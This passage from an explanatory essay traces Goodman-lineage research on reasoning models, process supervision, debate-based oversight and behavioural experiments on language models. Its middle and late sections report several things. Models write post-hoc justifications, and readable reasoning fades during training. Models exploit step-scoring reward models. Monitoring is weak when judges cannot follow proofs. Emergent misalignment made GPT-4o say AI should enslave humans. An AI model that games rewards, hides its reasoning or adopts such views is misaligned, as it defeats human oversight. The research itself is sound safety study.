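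The evidence is much stronger for backtracking than for the other three behaviours. Every set of prepared attempts that displayed any of the behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment can't show what verification or subgoals would do alone. After Llama had learned all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to vary with the task.

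They also tried preparing Llama with less artificial material, mathematical web pages that another Qwen model had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on pages rich in the behaviours and improved little after training on pages without them. But they had instructed the rewriting model to include the behaviours in the rich pages, so some of the benefit may have come from what it added.

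As the paper acknowledges, Dacheng Li and colleagues had already shown that models can learn from corrupted reasoning, which suggests that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its content. Zichen Liu and colleagues questioned whether this training produces a sudden "aha moment", which fits the finding that Qwen had the habits beforehand. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) addresses models that keep reasoning when they already have enough to answer. Its method finds the points where this happens, generates shorter continuations that still reach the right answer, and trains the model to prefer them.

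Poesia's work removes the need for people to supply the problems. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the system starts with only the axioms of a field such as arithmetic. One part proposes statements, another tries to prove them, and a proof checker checks the proofs. The proposer earns a reward for statements that the prover can prove, but only with difficulty, so the two improve together. According to Goodman's talk, the prover also got better at proving textbook theorems. Hard statements may still be uninteresting, so *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) has a system learn a measure of what is worth proving.

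### The link to commercial reasoning models

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that today's reasoning models learn through large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2022, STaR used the same core method of letting a model reason, checking its answer, and reinforcing what worked. This similarity suggests that the commercial models may descend from STaR, but doesn't establish it.

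When Tenenbaum introduced Goodman's talk in October 2024, OpenAI had just released o1, its first reasoning model. Tenenbaum said there was good reason to think that OpenAI had been scaling up something closely related to the group's ideas, but that nobody quite knew. OpenAI had not published its method, so he was making an informed guess as an outsider, and he was introducing a friend.

OpenAI could have gotten the idea elsewhere. STaR cites as an inspiration expert iteration, a method that Thomas Anthony and colleagues published in 2017. In expert iteration, a slow search finds good moves, a fast player learns to imitate them, and the improved player then guides the next search. Stanislas Polu and colleagues had applied the method to formal proofs shortly before STaR appeared, and Polu had earlier written a paper on theorem proving with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. STaR's worked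 examples came from Jason Wei and colleagues' paper on chain-of-thought prompting. Yuhuai Wu, who shared first authorship of STaR with Zelikman, also worked at Google Research, so the paper did not come only from Goodman's laboratory.

Gandhi and colleagues count STaR among older methods that levelled off after a few rounds, and they describe the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a notable breakthrough. DeepSeek used a fairly simple reinforcement learning algorithm, yet the model made large gains and learned to backtrack without being shown how. STaR alternates between collecting a large batch of attempts and retraining the original model, while DeepSeek's algorithm updates the model continually as it works. Researchers continued to build on STaR. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), by Gandhi and his co-authors, extends the STaR loop to training on the search for a solution.

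Zelikman says that he was a key contributor at xAI to "kicking off and scaling" reinforcement learning for reasoning for Grok 3, and that he helped build the recipe for training Grok 4 as an agent. If so, he brought the method he had developed in Goodman's group into xAI's main product. Others deserve credit too, such as Keiran Paster, who lists himself as a founding member of xAI's reasoning team, responsible for training and data recipes. Grok 3 also came out after o1, so xAI would probably have turned to this kind of training even without Zelikman.

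### Whether anyone can read the reasoning

A chain of thought is useful for safety if people can read it and see what a model is doing. STaR was not designed for that. When an audience member raised this in 2024, Goodman said the chain can be treated either as an explanation for people or as a set of internal computing steps. He and his students had taken the second view, and were not much concerned if people could no longer follow the chains.

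An appendix to *STaR* already points out that a model might choose an answer immediately and then write reasoning to justify it, so a biased choice could come with an innocent explanation. The training in *Quiet-STaR* does not reward readable thoughts. Zelikman and colleagues expected the thoughts to stay partly readable because they come from a model of ordinary language, but warned that nothing prevents the model from using harmful reasoning if it is useful.

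In later experiments, readable reasoning steps disappeared during training. Early in its Countdown training, Qwen commented on its attempts, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it just tried one combination after another, without comment, until it hit the target. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), the successor to *Quiet-STaR*, removes the steps by design. Its training shifts the model in stages from writing thoughts to predicting the next word without them, which saves the computation needed to write them and leaves no reasoning to read.

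Rewarding only the answer, whether in STaR or a later method, doesn't train a model to keep its reasoning steps readable. Goodman advised anyone who wants readable chains of reasoning to check whether people can follow them.

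## Checking the steps and testing the behaviour of models

A chain of thought can be easy to read without justifying its answer. Outcome supervision misses this fault when the answer is right. Process supervision can catch it because it trains or judges a system by its steps rather than its final result.

Suppose a model attempts 100 yes-or-no questions. In 20 attempts it reasons soundly and gets the right answer. In the other 80 it guesses, though it writes text that resembles reasoning, and about 40 of the guesses are right. A filter that keeps right answers keeps about 60 attempts, two thirds of them unsound. A perfect check of the steps would keep only the 20 sound ones.

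If a share *s* of the attempts is sound and a guess succeeds with probability *g*, the unsound share of what the outcome filter keeps is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

The filter works worst when the model is weak and guessing is easy. With five possible answers instead of two, *g* falls to 0.2 and the unsound share falls to 44 per cent. For a better model that reasons soundly 80 per cent of the time, the unsound share is 11 per cent even on yes-or-no questions.

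### Permitting only valid steps

Both conditions held when Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues tried STaR on logic puzzles in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023). They used LLaMA 13B, a small model from Meta, and PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions with premises such as "Every wumpus is feisty". Training the model for two rounds on every attempt that reached the right answer did not meaningfully improve it.

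That doesn't quite follow from the arithmetic alone. In the example above, a fifth of all attempts are sound, but a third of those kept are, so a model that reproduced that mix exactly would slowly get better. Poesia and colleagues' explanation is that the model picks up incorrect reasoning that fails on new problems. Jumping to a conclusion may also be easier to learn than deduction.

Their remedy, LogicGuide, stops the model from writing an invalid inference in the first place. Given "Every dog is a mammal" and "Sam is a dog", it works as follows:

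1. The model copies the premises and the question into logical notation, inside specially marked passages.
2. When it wants to draw a conclusion, it opens a passage marked as an inference.
3. Peano, a theorem-proving program by Poesia and Goodman, lists everything that follows in one step from what the model has written down so far.
4. The software blocks any text that isn't on the list. The model can write the formula for "Sam is a mammal" but not the one for "Sam is a cat". It then puts the conclusion into ordinary English and carries on.

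This guarantees that a conclusion follows from the model's translation of the premises, but the translation itself may be wrong. A bad translation usually left the model unable to prove anything, and only 1.6 per cent of guided solutions formally derived a wrong answer. When guided models ran out of inferences, they declined to answer 78 per cent of the time, while unguided models mostly guessed. None of the guided models' examples had shown them declining.

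A model can also take valid steps without reaching an answer, or reject a valid step it has taken. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam, a snake, was a sheep. It then output that this contradicted Sam being a snake, and stopped.

LogicGuide made STaR work on PrOntoQA. When the researchers trained LLaMA on all its guided attempts that reached the right answer, its accuracy rose from 72 to 80 per cent after one round. Some of those attempts, though, had guessed the answer after a few valid steps. When the researchers kept only attempts in which LogicGuide had certified the answer, accuracy reached 86 per cent.

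The training also helped with problems that are hard to put into logical notation. Poesia and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles, then tested it without LogicGuide on reasoning questions from law and business school admission tests. It scored 52.5 per cent before training, 58.3 per cent after training on unguided solutions and 65 per cent after training on guided ones. About half of the gain came from practice on the puzzles and the other half from LogicGuide.

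### Splitting an argument among strangers

Stuhlmüller co-founded Ought so that machine learning could help with open-ended questions such as "Should I get this medical procedure?", for which no program can list the valid next steps. Ought's main idea was factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small parts, each answered by someone who sees only that part. If this works, people could check a long argument that none of them could follow as a whole.

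In 2020 Ought published a test of the idea, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and three colleagues, including Stuhlmüller. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and wrote an argument for the claim either way. Someone else who had read the review added quotations that undermined the argument.

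With one level of splitting, participants saw the claim and short quotations for and against it. With two levels, the argument also had subclaims. Some participants judged whether the subclaims, if true, would support the main claim, and others judged whether the quotations supported a particular subclaim. No participant saw the review, and the organisers tried to show each of them only one step of any argument. At least four people rated each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

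People who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. Their median confidence was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right on 20 of 51 claims. The table gives the results for each version. The two-level version had 49 claims, and the others had 51.

| Version | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | True claims rejected | Accuracy |
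|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 | 2 | 23 | 55% |
| One level | 11 | 9 | 16 | 65% |
| Two levels | 11 | 10 | 14 | 69% |

The arguments helped, but less than the table suggests. After seeing the data, Ought chose how to combine several people's ratings of a step and how high the result had to be for the step to pass. It chose these settings separately for each version, which is how even the claims without arguments reached 55 per cent. Under two other settings that Ought reports, the two-level version scores 59 and 55 per cent.

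The experiment also did not show a clear difference between one level of splitting and two. That comparison matters most for factored cognition, because the method needs further splitting to let people check harder arguments. Participants in the two-level version also saw slightly more text at some steps, which should have helped them.

Ought lists other flaws in the experiment: participants disagreed widely about the same step, some judged several steps of one argument, and the staff who wrote the claims knew what the experiment was for. Splitting an argument into steps can also remove context that a judge needs. One review called a film's characters "brats" and "rich kids", and someone who saw only those words could reasonably believe that the characters were high-school students. The whole review made it clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. In Ought's formulation,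 a false claim could have a probability above 0.6 given the quotation and below 0.1 given the full text.

### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun set out the wider argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). It has five parts:

1. Process supervision can help where outcomes aren't available. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a policy forecast was right before training the next model, but people can judge the reasoning behind it today.
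2. A capable system that learns from an outcome measure will eventually find ways to score well without doing what people want, such as tampering with the sensors. A system made of parts with understood roles leaves less room for this.
3. Both approaches tend to entrench themselves, and outcome supervision does so more strongly.
4. It is still open which approach the most powerful systems will use.
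5. Researchers should therefore develop process supervision now, so that it is ready when people need it.

The benefits depend on whether long tasks can be split into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought calls the fundamental problem. Ought also concedes that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts each part to make the whole work. *Thoughts on process based supervision* (2023) raises the related objection that although an overseer can read the steps a model prints out, what the model does between them may remain obscure.

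The weakest claim is that process supervision could entrench itself. Ought imagines a system in which one component rejects any change that would blur the roles of the others. A reader asked why the people running the system would add such a component despite strong pressure to train everything for the final result. One reply was that they would worry about how a system trained only on results behaves in unfamiliar situations. That worry gives them a reason to care about the process, but it may not be strong enough to make them accept worse results.

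In a deliberately one-sided 2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against splitting up mental work. He said that companies have every incentive to divide such work well but are mostly bad at it. In his view, a business owner who knows contract law will write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because each lacks knowledge the other has. He also cited an earlier Ought experiment in which people took turns working on a programming puzzle for a few minutes each and passed on their notes. According to a participant, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually someone would ignore them and solve the puzzle alone.

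Rohin Shah, later a co-author of Goodman's at Google DeepMind, replied that copies of one AI model would have less reason than office workers to play politics, and that developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted the second point but said that researchers should then prioritise testing it on people. Ought's film reviews support Wentworth's side a little, since context was lost even though everyone had the same goal, but they provide little evidence about how well AI models could divide up work.

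Stuhlmüller and Byun write that their post arguing for process supervision contains almost no new ideas. They mainly credit anything new to Paul Christiano, who had proposed training models on hard questions by combining answers to easier ones, and to Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind. They thank Evans for comments and don't mention Goodman, who taught Stuhlmüller.

### What became of process supervision

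The first results from a large developer were encouraging. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two kinds of reward model, which score a language model's work, on a set of mathematics problems called MATH. One kind was trained on feedback about final answers and the other on feedback about every step. The kind trained on every step did significantly better, even when the researchers counted only correct final answers.

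The reasoning models that followed nevertheless learned largely from final answers. DeepSeek's researchers tried rewarding individual steps while developing R1 but gave up on it. They found it hard to decide whether a step was correct, and reported that models learn to exploit a reward model that scores the steps. This counts against the second part of Ought's argument, because a model can game a judge of its steps as well as of its results. Formal proofs largely avoid this problem, since a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

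Ought put its own version into Elicit, a tool for finding and summarising research papers. To answer "Was this a double-blind study?", Elicit could split the question until a model only had to check whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. Ought reported in August 2022 that about 10,000 people used the tool each month. It also said it could not avoid end-to-end training (training a whole system on its final output) and hoped only to reduce it. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

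### Weak judges of strong models

Goodman worked on a related problem at Google DeepMind, scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker models can judge work they could not do themselves. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one method, debate, in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

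*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Goodman is the tenth of the paper's eleven authors. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the answers, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. The researchers used 128 questions from each of nine sets, turned every question into a choice between two answers, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

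Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across all the tasks. The harder test is whether a judge does better with a debate than by answering alone:

| Task | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Only the debaters can read the source text | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Everyone has the same information, judge weaker than debaters | Little or no benefit; worse for the weakest judge |
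| Everyone has the same information, judge equal to debaters | Worse |
| Questions with images, judge equal to debaters | No significant difference |

When a source text was available, giving it to the judge worked better than holding a debate about it, so debate helped mainly by giving the judge missing information. Kenton and colleagues also point out that consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants have to argue for a wrong answer.

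They therefore looked separately at cases where the model argued for the answer it had chosen itself. When the model argued alone, as a consultant, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. This is perhaps the most useful result for everyday life because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge listening to a consultant.

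Some of the debates used PrOntoQA, the puzzles on which Poesia had tested LogicGuide. Kenton and colleagues read twelve of those debates in which the strongest judge chose wrongly. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. Pointing out a mistake may do little to help a judge who can't follow the proof. The study also used models not trained to debate, so it doesn't show whether training would make them more honest or just more persuasive.

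### Experiments on models

Researchers can also test a model's behaviour without examining its reasoning, as psychologists do with people. They change only one thing in a situation and see whether the answer changes.

Gandhi, Fränken, Gerstenberg and Goodman (2023) used this approach in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* to test whether models can keep track of what someone believes. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other, and the model has to answer what she believes is in the jug.

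The researchers drew up a causal template in which what a person sees affects what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together affect what they do. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, writing a sentence for each part. The researchers then made 25 versions of each story by including some sentences and leaving out others. They called the resulting 5,000 test items BigToM, after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for reasoning about other minds.

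A model that failed to account for the swap would answer "oat milk" whether or not Noor saw it, and would be right when she didn't. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave credit for that version only if the model also answered "almond milk" when Noor saw the swap. GPT-4 got both right 97 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent when the story stated her original belief. Many other 2023 models did badly, especially when the story stated that belief.

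The hardest questions required inferring a character's belief from her action. If Noor uses the milk for the customer's order, she probably missed the swap. This is inverse planning, as in the café example. People were right 82 per cent of the time when the character knew about the change and 72 per cent when she didn't. GPT-4 got both versions right only 40 per cent of the time, or about 50 per cent when given one worked example. The comparison is rough because people's scores are for each version separately.

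GPT-4 scored about as well on stories written by another model, Claude 2, as on stories it wrote itself, which eases the concern that testing it on its own stories is circular. Working out what Noor believes when the story doesn't say whether she saw her colleague swap the milk is also a different skill from knowing that she saw it.

In their work on emergent misalignment, Evans and his collaborators change the model's training instead of the story it reads. In 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training data paired the same code with requests explaining that it was for a security class, so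 the code's apparent purpose also mattered.

In a follow-up from December 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues showed that even harmless training data can change how a model answers unrelated questions. After they trained a model to give outdated names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and cited the telegraph as a recent invention. No known source ties this line of work to Goodman. Its careful controls resemble a psychologist's, but they are little evidence of a link because many other fields use controls too.

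At Anthropic, Tamkin has studied how people use a model rather than running experiments on it. In 2024 he and his colleagues introduced Clio, a system in which Claude summarises conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group with private details left out. Analysts can then see what people use Claude for without reading individual conversations. In 2025 Kunal Handa, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to match more than four million conversations to a US government list of job tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the use. In about 36 per cent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the job's tasks. They classed 57 per cent of the use as helping someone do a task and 43 per cent as doing it for them. The data covered only one company's users and didn't show whether they went on to use Claude's answers.

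Handa and Tamkin had also led the AmbiBench study, which Goodman co-authored, before they worked together at Anthropic. But Clio has little to do with unclear requests, and no known source credits Goodman with Clio or the study of job tasks.
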